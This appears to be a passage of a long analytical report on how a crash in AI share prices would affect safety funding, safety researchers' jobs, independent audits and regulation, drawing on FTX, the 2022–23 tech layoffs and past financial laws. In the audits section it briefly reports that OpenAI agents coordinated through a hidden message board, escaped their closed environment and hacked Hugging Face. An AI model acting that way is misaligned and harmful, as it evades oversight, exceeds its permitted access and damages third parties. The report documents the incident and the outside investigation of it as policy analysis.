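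Other donors did not fill the gap quickly. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) paused most new grants in its long-term programmes that November and resumed about two months later with a higher bar. Good Ventures paid out $344 million for all causes in the year to June 2022, $338 million the next year and $377 million the year after. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Neither donor's increase came close to $160 million, though Good Ventures may have shifted money towards AI within its total. By 2025 Coefficient's two funds for catastrophic risks were giving $409 million, so the field probably took two to three years to recover.

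Unlike the FTX collapse, a fall in AI share prices would leave donors with some of their money and give nobody a reason to demand old grants back. But it would hit most of the large donors at once, whereas other large donors could carry on after FTX failed. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having many funders helps less if they all own the same shares.

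The filings from 2022 also show that a foundation can keep giving through a bad market. Meta's shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. Good Ventures' net assets fell by a tenth in the year to June 2022, yet its payments to charity rose from $168 million to $344 million. New contributions to the foundation then rose from $170 million to $1.9 billion, while its payments fell by 2%. In those years its giving depended on its plans much more than on the market.

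### A stress test

A simple formula gives a starting estimate of how much giving would fall in a crash:

fall in giving = sum over funders of (share of total giving × part of wealth in AI shares × fall in AI share prices)

Coefficient provides 54% of the total. If a quarter of its donors' wealth is in AI shares and those shares fall by 30%, its contribution to the fall is 0.54 × 0.25 × 0.30, or about 4% of all giving. The two cases below use these assumptions:

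- Giving starts from the 2026 figures above, including the double counting.
- Each funder cuts its giving in proportion to its loss of wealth.
- AI shares fall by 30% in the mild case and 70% in the severe one. The Nasdaq index fell by about 78% between its peak in March 2000 and its low in October 2002.
- The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is entirely in OpenAI, whose value falls as much as other AI shares.
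- Astralis's donors have 10% of their wealth in AI shares in the mild case and 30% in the severe one. Both figures are guesses.
- Every other funder has 25% in the mild case, which was Good Ventures' share in 2023, and 60% in the severe case, a guess that allows for rising prices and private holdings.
- Other investments hold their value in the mild case and fall by 25% in the severe one.

| Funder | Giving in 2026 ($ million) | Lost in mild case | Lost in severe case |
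|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 75 | 520 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 75 | 175 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 200 | 15 | 104 |
| Macroscopic | 100 | 8 | 52 |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | 3 | 39 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 64 | 5 | 33 |
| Seven smaller funders | 138 | 10 | 72 |
| Total | 1,852 | 191 (10%) | 995 (54%) |

The OpenAI Foundation gives only a quarter as much as Coefficient, but in the mild case it loses as much, because all its wealth is in one company. In the severe case more than half the money disappears, though the remaining $857 million would still be about one and a half times what donors gave in 2025. The damage would come from the speed of the drop, since organisations have hired staff and signed leases for a 2026 budget.

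The assumption that funders cut grants in proportion to their losses is the weakest in the list. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million in grants is about 0.2% of its stake. After a 70% fall, the same grants would be about 0.6% of what remained, so the foundation could easily maintain them if it could turn some shares into cash. Coefficient would find this harder. Good Ventures had $7.94 billion in June 2024, and the severe case would reduce that to $3.8 billion. Without new money from Moskovitz and Tuna, that would cover Coefficient's $1 billion a year on catastrophic risks for almost four years, or all of its giving, which is on track for $2 billion this year, for less than two years.

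If both funders kept their giving steady, the fall would shrink to 2% in the mild case and 16% in the severe one. But they could also cut by more than they lost. If Coefficient stopped making new grants for six months while it worked out what it could afford, total giving would fall by $500 million, or 27%. That is more than twice the loss in the mild case, and caution alone could cause it. Coefficient's pause after FTX collapsed lasted about two months, even though the losses were not its own.

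American private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, so the legal minimum falls whenever their assets do. In the year to June 2023 Good Ventures had to pay out $197 million and paid $338 million. It can count earlier overpayments, $271 million by then, towards later minimums, so the law would do little to stop it from making deep cuts. But it had already promised $188 million in grants that it had not yet paid. Grants that run for several years would protect their recipients at first, so most of the cuts would reach them a year or two after the crash.

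These estimates cover only philanthropy. They leave out the companies' own research, which may be larger, and any new giving by Anthropic's founders and staff. They also depend heavily on how Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation behave, since those two funders provide two-thirds of the expected total. Moskovitz and Tuna could do more to protect the field by announcing now how they would respond to a crash than most smaller donors could by selling their AI shares.

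### Whether safety donors should own AI shares

Mission hedging here means deliberately owning AI shares. The argument for it is that safety money does more good if AI advances quickly, which is when AI shares should be worth most.

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and each dollar does twice as much good if progress is fast. A donor with $100 million in ordinary shares has $100 million either way. A donor with the same amount in AI shares ends up with $160 million if progress is fast and $40 million if it is slow, which also averages $100 million. If a dollar does one unit of good when progress is slow, the ordinary shares fund 200 million units in the fast case and 100 million in the slow one, an average of 150 million. The AI shares fund 320 million and 40 million, an average of 180 million. The hedge therefore does 20% more good on average with the same expected money.

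The hedge works only if share prices and the need for safety work move together. If progress is fast in both futures and share prices are a gamble, the AI portfolio achieves either 320 million or 80 million units, and its average of 200 million is the same as what the ordinary portfolio achieves every time. In practice the AI portfolio would do worse, because an organisation that lays people off when funds are short and hires them back later loses a lot of what they knew. Prices can fall while the technology keeps improving, as they did in China in 2026, and estimates of how a bust would slow AI point to a delay of months or a few years. A donor who wants insurance against fast AI progress should therefore hold some AI shares, but also enough cash and bonds to support grantees through a crash in which the technology keeps improving.

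A donor also has to consider what other donors own. A foundation invested heavily in AI adds useful variety if the others invest cautiously. But if most of the large donors have made the same bet, as the AI safety donors seem to have done, another donor hedging this way gives the field more money in a boom and leaves it shorter of money in a bust.

Mission hedging also creates a conflict of interest. A foundation that owns shares in AI companies gains when they do well, yet it may be paying for research or lobbying that would restrain them. Coefficient addressed this in October 2026. When it and Good Ventures invest in private AI or biosecurity companies, they now by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, so that nobody can say their AI policy work serves their own investments. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of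 dollars by the end of 2027, according to the charity's page.

This resolves the conflict but removes the hedge, because if those companies do well as AI advances quickly, the extra money will go to malaria, not safety. It also leaves open what Good Ventures does with its shares in listed companies such as Nvidia, where its 2023 holdings were much larger. A fund with small holdings spread across the whole market would have little reason to favour any one AI company. The OpenAI Foundation has the most extreme conflict, because it appoints the board of the company whose shares fund its grants. It could hardly sell its entire stake without giving up much of its influence over the company.

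### Who would pay for audits

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, coordinating through a hidden message board, broke out of their closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers. Redwood depends on philanthropy, including a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. Berger told Smith that an organisation like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

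TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that money for audits will come increasingly from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that the auditors examine. If those shares fall, the article argues, the budget for audits will shrink just as the case for them grows stronger.

A crash would threaten safety funding less today than in the next few years. Coefficient's money comes mainly from the Facebook fortune, but its main foundation listed no Meta shares in 2023 and had most of its wealth outside listed AI companies. Redwood's grant was also less than half a percent of Good Ventures' assets in June 2024, so a donor who cared about audits could protect it even in the severe case by cutting something else. The danger is greater for auditors who come to depend on gifts from Anthropic employees, because those employees could lose their jobs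 and much of their savings in the same month.

The article does not show that a crash would strengthen the case for audits. The Hugging Face breach happened during a boom, and companies that train fewer models in a bust would create fewer new dangers. But existing models would stay in use, progress would continue at a slower pace, and companies short of money would be tempted to skip checks. A crash would still be a problem, because the need for audits would probably fall by less than the money for them.

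Auditors also need access, which money cannot buy. Greenblatt and the METR researchers could work at OpenAI because the company invited them. A company at risk of failing, with nervous lenders and a falling share price, would have good reason not to invite anyone who might find something embarrassing.

Donors can at least protect a grantee's funding before a crash. In September 2026 Coefficient said it was giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years. If Redwood receives that money early and keeps it in cash or short-term government bonds, it can keep working through a crash that halves its donors' wealth. If the money instead stays in shares until each payment is due, Redwood still depends on what Coefficient decides after the crash.

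## Where safety researchers go when companies cut back

Money that a donor sets aside before a crash is useful only if safety organisations can find skilled people to hire. Safety teams bring in little revenue, so an AI company short of cash might cut them first. But layoffs and falling pay could send skilled people to nonprofits and government bodies, which now struggle to hire and keep them. The technology layoffs of 2022–23 show which teams companies cut, and the dot-com bust shows where skilled people go afterwards.

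### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed public count of AI safety jobs, from September 2025, came to about 1,100 full-time jobs. Its compiler searched the web for organisations that work on AI safety, then guessed the number of safety staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The table groups that list by type of employer, leaves out one duplicate entry and rounds to the nearest ten.

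| Employer | Technical research, 2025 | Policy and advocacy, 2025 | Both, late 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent groups | 270 | 330 | 760 |
| Universities | 130 | 50 | 220 |
| Leading AI companies | 90 | 20 | 370 |
| Other companies | 70 | 0 | 80 |
| Government | 50 | 90 | 180 |
| Total | 610 | 490 | 1,610 |

The last column assumes that most employers kept growing at the rates the compiler found, 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for policy staff. For the leading AI companies it uses a newer figure, because the 2025 count was clearly too low. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, reported 373 people working on safety at four companies, about 3.4% of their staff.

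The estimate of 1,600 could be too high or too low. "Safety" can mean anything from alignment research to removing abusive users, and the two counts may define it differently. METR grew from 31 people to 35 in the year after the count, well below the assumed rate. But the compiler left out many academics who do safety research without calling it that, and listed 10 technical staff at one Berkeley centre that had about 18. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has estimated that several thousand people work on major AI risks, according to *Safety Research & Resources*, an unsigned wiki.

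If the estimate is roughly right, companies of all kinds employ a little over a quarter of the field, so layoffs at companies could not remove most safety researchers. They could, however, remove many of those who work directly on the newest models.

### Which teams lost their jobs in 2022–23

In 2022 interest rates rose, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut staff. Field and Vanian (2023) covered many of the cuts to ethics and safety teams in the CNBC article *Tech layoffs ravage the teams that fight online misinformation and hate speech*. The newsletter Platformer reported the details of Microsoft's cuts.

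| Company | Cuts to all staff | Cuts to ethics and safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | About half (November 2022) | About 15% of trust and safety; all but one of the ethical AI team |
| Meta | 13% (November 2022), then another 10,000 jobs from March 2023 | Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen, disbanded in September 2022; later, more than 100 jobs in trust, integrity and responsibility |
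| Google | 6% (January 2023) | About a third of Jigsaw, a unit that works on misinformation and extremism |
| Microsoft | Under 5% (January 2023) | Ethics and society team: 30 people in 2020, about 7 after October 2022, none after March 2023 |

People on small teams that advised others on ethics were far more likely to lose their jobs than the average employee. This was not always true of trust and safety departments, which remove illegal posts and deal with abuse. In Twitter's first round of layoffs, they lost a much smaller share of their people than the rest of the company. Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, needed moderators every day to keep advertisers from leaving and regulators from suing, whereas nothing on the site stopped working when the ethical AI team left.

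Later figures from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, fit this explanation. Between October 2022 and May 2023, Twitter's trust and safety workforce, including contractors, fell by about 30%, while total staff fell by about 80%. But the number of engineers who built the safety tools fell from 279 to 55, also 80%, so the company kept much of its daily moderation but lost most of the people who could improve it.

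In January 2024 Twitter, by then called X, announced plans to hire 100 moderators in Texas. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethical AI team, co-founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI models. Microsoft never rebuilt its ethics and society team, but other employees did similar work, and the company reported that its responsible AI staff grew from about 350 in 2023 to more than 400 a year later. Meta broke up another team, Responsible AI, in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Two of the four companies, Microsoft and Meta, therefore employed people to work on AI risks mostly inside or alongside product teams.

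These layoffs are an imperfect guide to an AI bust. All four companies except Twitter were profitable and about to spend much more on AI, so they could afford to hire again. Most of the teams also dealt with social media or fairness and had little to do with keeping control of advanced AI. If AI companies behaved the same way, they would keep the staff who test models before release and block misuse, because customers and regulators would notice if they were gone. Researchers working on problems that future models might cause would be easier to cut.

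OpenAI has closed teams of that second kind even though it was not short of money. In 2024 it dissolved its group working on how to control very advanced AI, and that September it set up a Mission Alignment team. It disbanded that team in February 2026 and moved its six members into research and product groups. The Chinese business site Huxiu counts Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems until July 2026, as the sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the new structure would let safety staff influence decisions about models and products earlier. That may be true, but a researcher inside a product group has less freedom to study problems that don't arise in current products.

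Huxiu reports that, among the earlier leavers, Jan Leike and Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic, and Miles Brundage and Steven Adler left for nonprofit work. Brundage later founded AVERI, an institute that designs standards for auditing AI companies. In a boom, a researcher who falls out with one company can move to a competitor with similar models and computing power. An industry-wide bust would close that route, because the competitors would be cutting staff too.

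Companies' hiring hints at which jobs they would try to protect. Epoch AI found that over a year the share of open jobs related to sales rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Many of those jobs involve helping customers install AI, and a company that needed revenue to pay its lenders would be slow to cut them.

### Would nonprofits and government gain people?

METR offers salaries of up to $503,000 and still cannot find enough staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR can raise the money it needs but is limited by a lack of people, according to the Chinese finance site JRJ (2026). Barnes would like METR to be many times larger.

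Governments are in a weaker position. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, and the ordinary American federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. These limits largely explain why government institutes have trouble keeping people, a problem Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving has complained about. Politics adds to the problem by making the jobs less secure. In February 2025 Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left soon after the change of administration, and news reports said that its parent agency was preparing to dismiss hundreds of recently hired workers. Most of the institute's staff were recent hires because it was barely a year old.

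A fall in pay at AI companies would narrow the gap, and because these companies pay staff partly in shares, it could happen without any manager deciding to cut pay. Someone who has already sold a few million dollars of stock can also afford to work for a government salary, but someone whose shares collapse before they can sell any may need the highest wage on offer. Which effect is stronger depends on when the crash comes, and most Anthropic employees cannot yet sell the bulk of their shares.

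The best study of technology workers after the dot-com crash suggests that pay adjusts slowly. In *The Long-Term Consequences of the Tech Bubble on Skilled Workers' Earnings*, Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray used French records that link employees to their employers over time. They compared skilled people who took their first job in information technology during the late 1990s boom with similar people who started elsewhere in the same years. The technology entrants started with wages about 5% higher but earned about 6% less fifteen years later.

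Hombert and Matray think the workers who joined during the boom learned skills that quickly went out of date. They also considered whether the boom drew in weaker workers, but the spread of wages in each group did not fit that explanation.

A relative fall of about eleven points over fifteen years would do little to make a government salary competitive with half a million dollars. French wages move less than American ones, and the pay of star AI researchers could drop much further, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that a bust quickly makes skilled people cheap to hire. The finding about skills may matter more for AI safety. Managers at some leading companies told MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety work, that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. A researcher who returned after spending a bust outside the field would find that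 its methods had changed, as Lisp programmers did after the 1980s.

The bust of the early 2000s kept young people out of computer science but gave universities more researchers for a while. The Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey covers American and Canadian departments that grant doctorates. The American departments had almost 16,000 newly declared computer science majors in autumn 2000 and about 8,000 in autumn 2007. Doctorates rose from about 850 in the 2001–02 academic year to almost 1,800 in 2006–07. A doctorate takes five or six years, so many of the 2006–07 graduates had started just as the jobs were disappearing.

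Universities could gain researchers again. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that AI companies are drawing away the professors and students whose expertise society needs to govern AI. A bust would ease that, but the gain would be slow. If less investment delays powerful AI by only a year or two, a student who starts a doctorate during the bust will finish too late to help.

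### Why free people are not the same as capacity

Safety organisations already have many more applicants than they can use. By one estimate from April 2026, research fellowships would graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, more than the whole field employs. Most are junior and need supervision.

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a shortage of senior people was a major limit on growth, even where there was money. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations hire people who can choose their own research questions and need little supervision. They rely heavily on references from researchers they know, because a bad hire takes up scarce supervision. The interviews were mostly about technical work, and MATS treats the results as impressions rather than statistics.

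Some staff laid off by AI companies would have the experience these organisations lack, so a bust might help the organisations more than another intake of students would. The laid-off staff would still need a reference from someone in the field, and many have never worked on safety. MATS also heard that AI is raising the standard for new hires. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, whereas juniors tend to accept it. Organisations expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

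Suppose one in five of the field's 1,600 people can supervise, and each can take on two newcomers a year. The field could then absorb about 640 people a year. At $300,000 each for pay and other costs, employing them would take $192 million in the first year, almost exactly what the mild crash in the earlier stress test takes away from donors. All three assumptions are guesses, but the event that frees the researchers also shrinks the budgets that could employ them.

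Hiring whole firms might get around the shortage of supervisors, because a firm brings its own managers. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) searched 403 firms with 3.3 million employees and estimated that about 1,100 highly skilled machine-learning researchers work at consultancies, with a range of 250 to almost 3,200. The study then approached 97 firms with a trial task. Twenty applied, eight took part, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical safety work. These firms can be hired without a crash, but a crash would probably lower their prices as other AI clients disappeared.

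Auditing has the same shortage. Several proposed American laws would have independent bodies inspect AI companies, but *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to carry out demanding inspections. One bill in Massachusetts would require a fresh assessment of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Laid-off safety staff would be well suited to this work because they know how the companies operate, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired when the market recovers has a conflict of interest.

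### What a researcher loses on leaving

Someone who leaves an AI company can no longer study its unreleased models, its training runs or the records of how its own staff use AI. They also lose computing power that few nonprofits could afford, and colleagues who can explain a model's odd behavior because they built it. If a bust left cheap chips for rent, the computing power would be easier to replace, but outsiders would still rarely get the rest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments do not draw extensively on non-public information, though auditors in older industries routinely do.

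Much safety work needs little or no inside access to AI companies. This includes policy research, forecasting, the mathematics of how AI systems might pursue goals, and tests of models already on sale. It also includes a good deal of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because researchers can examine the inner workings of models that anyone may download. These models are similar enough to the leading ones for many purposes, but a danger that appears first in the strongest systems will not show up in them.

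Other safety work can only be done inside the company. Outsiders can't check whether a new training method makes an unreleased model deceptive, or watch for AI agents misbehaving on the company's own computers. MATS found that turning research into working safeguards also has to be done inside the company. An engineer who makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often must check that it hasn't become worse at coding or following instructions, which requires the company's own systems and years of industry experience. Companies usually give these jobs to engineers they already employ.

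If AI companies cut jobs as technology companies did in 2022–23, these engineers would be fairly safe, because the product depends on them. Theorists would be more likely to lose their jobs but could continue much of their work elsewhere. The most serious loss would be the researchers who study unreleased models for problems that no customer has yet noticed. A company could dismiss them without affecting its sales, and even a well-funded nonprofit could not restore their access to the models.

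## Whether regulation follows booms or busts

An AI company that dismisses the researchers who study its unreleased models usually breaks no law. A government could change that by requiring outside inspections or a minimum of safety testing. Campaigners who hope for a crash think it would make such rules easier to pass, while policy advocates who fear one think it would make them harder to pass. Each side finds some support in political scientists' research on how public attention to a problem rises and fades, and in legal scholars' research on why so many financial laws follow market crashes.

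### How attention to a problem rises and fades

The economist Anthony Downs proposed the best-known theory of public attention half a century ago, when Americans had suddenly become worried about pollution. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that most domestic problems go through an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. The problem exists, often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
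2. Dramatic events alert the public, and politicians promise that they can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Some people get discouraged, others avoid a subject they find threatening, and others get bored. A newer issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm are still there.

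Downs's example of the last stage was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency that still existed after news coverage of poverty had faded. The example became weaker in 1981, when the government closed the agency's successor, but Head Start, a preschool programme the office started, is still running.

Downs based his theory on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting the 2,071 times the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, either when public concern was highest or just afterwards. In the five areas where the paper compares activity before and after the peak decade, the level was on average 66% higher afterwards.

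That supports Downs's view that governments keep much of what they build during an alarm, but the measure is crude. It counts closures and reshuffles along with new bodies, and it shows little about how strict the rules were. Peters and Hogwood also had to leave out areas that peaked in the 1930s because they had no earlier figures. One was public works, where they counted 16 changes in the 1930s, one in the 1960s and none in the 1970s.

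They found a process they call succession, in which governments create a burst of new organisations and then typically replace them with others that deal with similar problems. Something similar has already happened to the British and American AI safety institutes. The two governments founded them around the end of 2023, when alarm about chatbots was at its height, and have since renamed them and changed their priorities without closing them.

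Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly, the arrangements behind it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and it was not, or was no longer, exciting in itself. The danger of losing control of AI meets the first two conditions but not yet the third, because a striking new ability appears every few months and can renew the alarm. A crash that slowed the release of new models would remove some of that excitement. It would also give the public a newer and more personal problem, the loss of savings and jobs, and Downs expected attention to an old problem to end when a new one replaced it.

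### Why financial laws follow crashes

In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, Stuart Banner, then a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, looked for the causes of new share-trading rules in England and America since the 1690s. He found that crashes led to bursts of regulation, while faster stagecoaches, the telegraph and the telephone changed how people traded but did not lead to such bursts. He lists six periods of falling prices in 18th-century London, and Parliament considered new rules during or soon after five of them.

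Banner argues that the public always distrusts speculators, but that this distrust has little effect while prices are rising, because too many people are making money to want restrictions. When prices fall, opposition to restrictions disappears, and some of the market's former defenders join its critics. He calls regulation after crashes a general trend, since some crashes led to no new law and some laws came without a crash.

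John Coffee of Columbia Law School added an account of what happens next, which he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) starts from the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small, well-funded groups usually beat large, scattered ones. Banks are few and have a lot at stake in every rule, while investors are numerous and poorly organised, so in normal times the banks win. A crash makes people angry enough that an ambitious politician can gain by organising them, and a law passes. As the anger fades, regulators implement the law with growing hesitation and enforce it weakly, and eventually legislators cut it back.

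Coffee's oldest example, Britain's Bubble Act of 1720, is a poor one. He presents it as Parliament's furious response to the collapse of the South Sea Company, but it became law in June, during the boom, and the company's shares didn't collapse until the autumn. Coffee himself notes that the company supported the act to get rid of competitors.

Scholars who dislike post-crash laws mostly agree with Coffee about the timing. Larry Ribstein of the University of Illinois popularised the name "bubble laws", the title of Ribstein (2003). These critics argue that a panicked Congress regulates crudely and should wait. As an example of the swing in mood, Kurdas (2010), in *The Insider Trading Regulatory Bubble*, says that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), America's market regulator, went easy on the fraudster Bernard Madoff for years, then launched an all-out campaign against insider trading.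 One remedy is to give post-crash laws an expiry date. A commentator quoted in *Regulating After Crises* (2011), on Josh Blackman's blog, praised the expiry clauses in the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law, because they forced Congress to debate its most controversial powers again in a calmer atmosphere. Coffee replies that by the time calm returns, the industry is back in control.

The two camps also disagree about how long such laws last. Roberta Romano of Yale argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that crisis laws are very hard to repeal, because the American system gives so many people the power to block a change, and so rules accumulate with each crisis. Coffee thinks they weaken over time. Both can be right, because Congress can leave a statute on the books while regulators write weak rules under it or stop enforcing them.

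A study of corporate scandals and regulation in 26 countries over 200 years tests the timing more broadly. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, it mainly found that scandals tend to come before regulation. It found no evidence that the rules then reduced misconduct. More regulation predicted more scandals later, partly because firms moved their activities to areas without rules. Better detection may also explain part of that result, since regulators can prosecute only misconduct that breaks a written rule.

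In *The Next Epidemic*, Gerding (2006) found that stock market bubbles almost always coincide with waves of fraud, and argued that bubbles themselves weaken existing securities regulation. If the same is true of AI, the years before a crash should be a bad time to enforce laws as well as to pass new ones.

### Sarbanes–Oxley and the rules on cryptocurrency

The dot-com bust shows that falling share prices alone may not lead to regulation. American technology shares peaked in March 2000, and Congress passed no major law in response for more than two years. In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after investors learned that its accounts were false. In June 2002 WorldCom admitted that it had hidden billions of dollars of costs. Congress then passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act with only three votes against, and President Bush signed it on 30 July, 28 months after the peak but less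 than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

Most of the act deals with auditors, as the Cato Institute's *Remarks at the COMMIT Forum* (2012) point out. The act created a board to oversee them and limited the other services they could sell to companies whose accounts they checked. One of its eleven parts covers disclosure. The law addressed dishonest accounting, the part of the disaster that could be blamed on particular people, but nothing in it would have stopped investors from overpaying for internet companies or telecom firms from borrowing too much to lay cable.

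Companies soon attacked section 404(b), which required auditors to report on a firm's internal financial controls. A new standard from the oversight board turned that report into a full audit, which was expensive for small companies. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) traces how the board relaxed its standard for smaller firms and how Congress exempted many newly listed companies in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012. Congress had already exempted smaller companies permanently in the 2010 Dodd–Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 crash. The economy was still recovering from that crash in 2012, and this became an argument for loosening Sarbanes–Oxley, which had followed an earlier crash. The rest of Sarbanes–Oxley, including the board, survived these changes.

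Cryptocurrency had its own crash in 2022. In May the "stablecoin" TerraUSD, which was supposed to stay worth a dollar, became almost worthless, and in November the exchange FTX collapsed after using its customers' money. The European Union adopted a broad law on crypto assets in May 2023, which has applied in full since December 2024. The European Commission had proposed the law in September 2020, largely because Facebook had announced plans for its own currency, and negotiators had settled the main terms by June 2022. This case doesn't fit Banner's pattern, because a new technology led to financial regulation before the market fell.

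American officials had no new crypto statute, so they used old ones. The SEC sued the exchange Coinbase in June 2023 under laws Congress passed after the crash of 1929. In January 2025, after a change of president, the commission withdrew accounting guidance that had discouraged banks from holding customers' crypto, and a month later it dropped the Coinbase case. In April Congress repealed a tax-reporting rule for some crypto trading platforms. The Coinbase case had lasted 20 months, while opponents of section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had needed eight years to win their first exemption from Congress.

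Congress finally passed a crypto law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025, when bitcoin was at a record price and the industry had spent more than $100 million on the previous year's elections. The act makes stablecoin issuers hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of coins. It addresses the kind of failure that destroyed TerraUSD, but not the kind that destroyed FTX, because it doesn't regulate exchanges. The industry wanted the law because clear rules would attract cautious customers.

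| Crash | Law | Delay | Harm the law addressed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street, October 1929 | Securities Act and Glass–Steagall Act, 1933 | About three and a half years | Misleading share sales; banks' risky dealings in shares | Largely intact until the 1980s |
| Dot-com, March 2000 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act, July 2002 | 28 months | False company accounts | Exemptions for smaller and newer firms |
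| Housing, September 2008 | Dodd–Frank Act, July 2010 | 22 months | Failures of large banks; unfair lending | Fewer banks under the strictest rules from 2018 |
| Crypto, November 2022 | EU crypto law, May 2023 | Six months, but proposed in 2020 | Investors' and customers' losses | In full effect from December 2024 |
| Crypto, November 2022 | GENIUS Act, July 2025 | 32 months | Runs on stablecoins | Too recent to judge |

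The delays are measured from the start of the 1929 crash, the peak of technology shares in 2000, and the collapses of Lehman Brothers and FTX.

### Whom these laws protect

All of the laws in the table protect people with money at stake (shareholders, depositors, borrowers and customers) because a crash hurts them. An AI crash would hurt many of them again. About 62% of Americans own shares, according to a Gallup survey cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a crash as large as the dot-com one could cost American households more than $20 trillion. None of these losses would come from an AI system doing something dangerous.

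The Dodd–Frank Act is the most useful comparison because it was meant to prevent a diffuse danger as well as punish a past offence. That danger was systemic risk, the risk that one bank's failure would bring down others. Coffee called systemic risk a "political orphan". Hardly anyone campaigns to reduce it, the rules are technical, and even investors' usual representatives may oppose them because careful banks lend less. By 2018 Congress had raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, regulators had loosened limits on banks' trading, and draft rules on bankers' bonuses had not been adopted.

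Catastrophic risk from AI has the same weaknesses, and another is that a fall in AI shares would not show lawmakers what an AI system out of control could do. In 2010, by contrast, voters had just seen what a chain of bank failures did, so Congress had a recent disaster to legislate against. Coffee also thinks that laws last longer when the public can picture a villain whose misdeeds match the reforms, as it could after 1929. The villains of an AI crash would be executives, chipmakers who lent to their own customers, and private lenders, which points towards rules on accounts and loans.

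Investor protection could still help safety indirectly. Anthropic's listing documents warn that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Tangermann (2026) notes in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. A listed company that misleads shareholders about a serious danger can face lawsuits, and Sarbanes–Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Stricter disclosure rules after a crash might therefore make companies reveal facts about safety as well as debt. But these rules concern what investors know, so a company could accurately describe a dangerous system in its annual report and continue building it.

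A law passed after a crash could also include safety provisions that someone had already drafted. Romano complains that Congress adopts ready-made solutions in a crisis, whether or not they fit. This gives campaigners an opportunity, and it is the main reason to write proposals such as Ramzanali's in advance. But the ready-made proposals with the most support after a crash would probably be about monopolies, bailouts and jobs.

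Regulation that follows a bust would also lag AI progress. Even if the bust halved the pace of that progress, the length of task AI can do would double about three times in the 22 months that Dodd–Frank took to become law, and would pass a month of skilled work. Regulators would then still have to write the detailed rules.

### The rules at the end of 2026

A loss of public interest affects existing laws and proposals differently. A law stays in force until there are enough votes to repeal it, though it does little without staff to enforce it. A proposal needs sponsors, time in the legislature and a reason to act now. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft policy on medical software lacked that urgency and sat unfinished from the 1980s until 2005.

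The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest general duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Developers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people.

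Europe made this retreat during a boom, when its politicians worried about falling behind America and China, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. That counts against Coffee's argument that EU laws are hard to undo because no single party runs the whole EU, so lobbyists cannot win by capturing one leader or one election. He may still be right about outright repeal, since the amendment postponed the duties without removing them.

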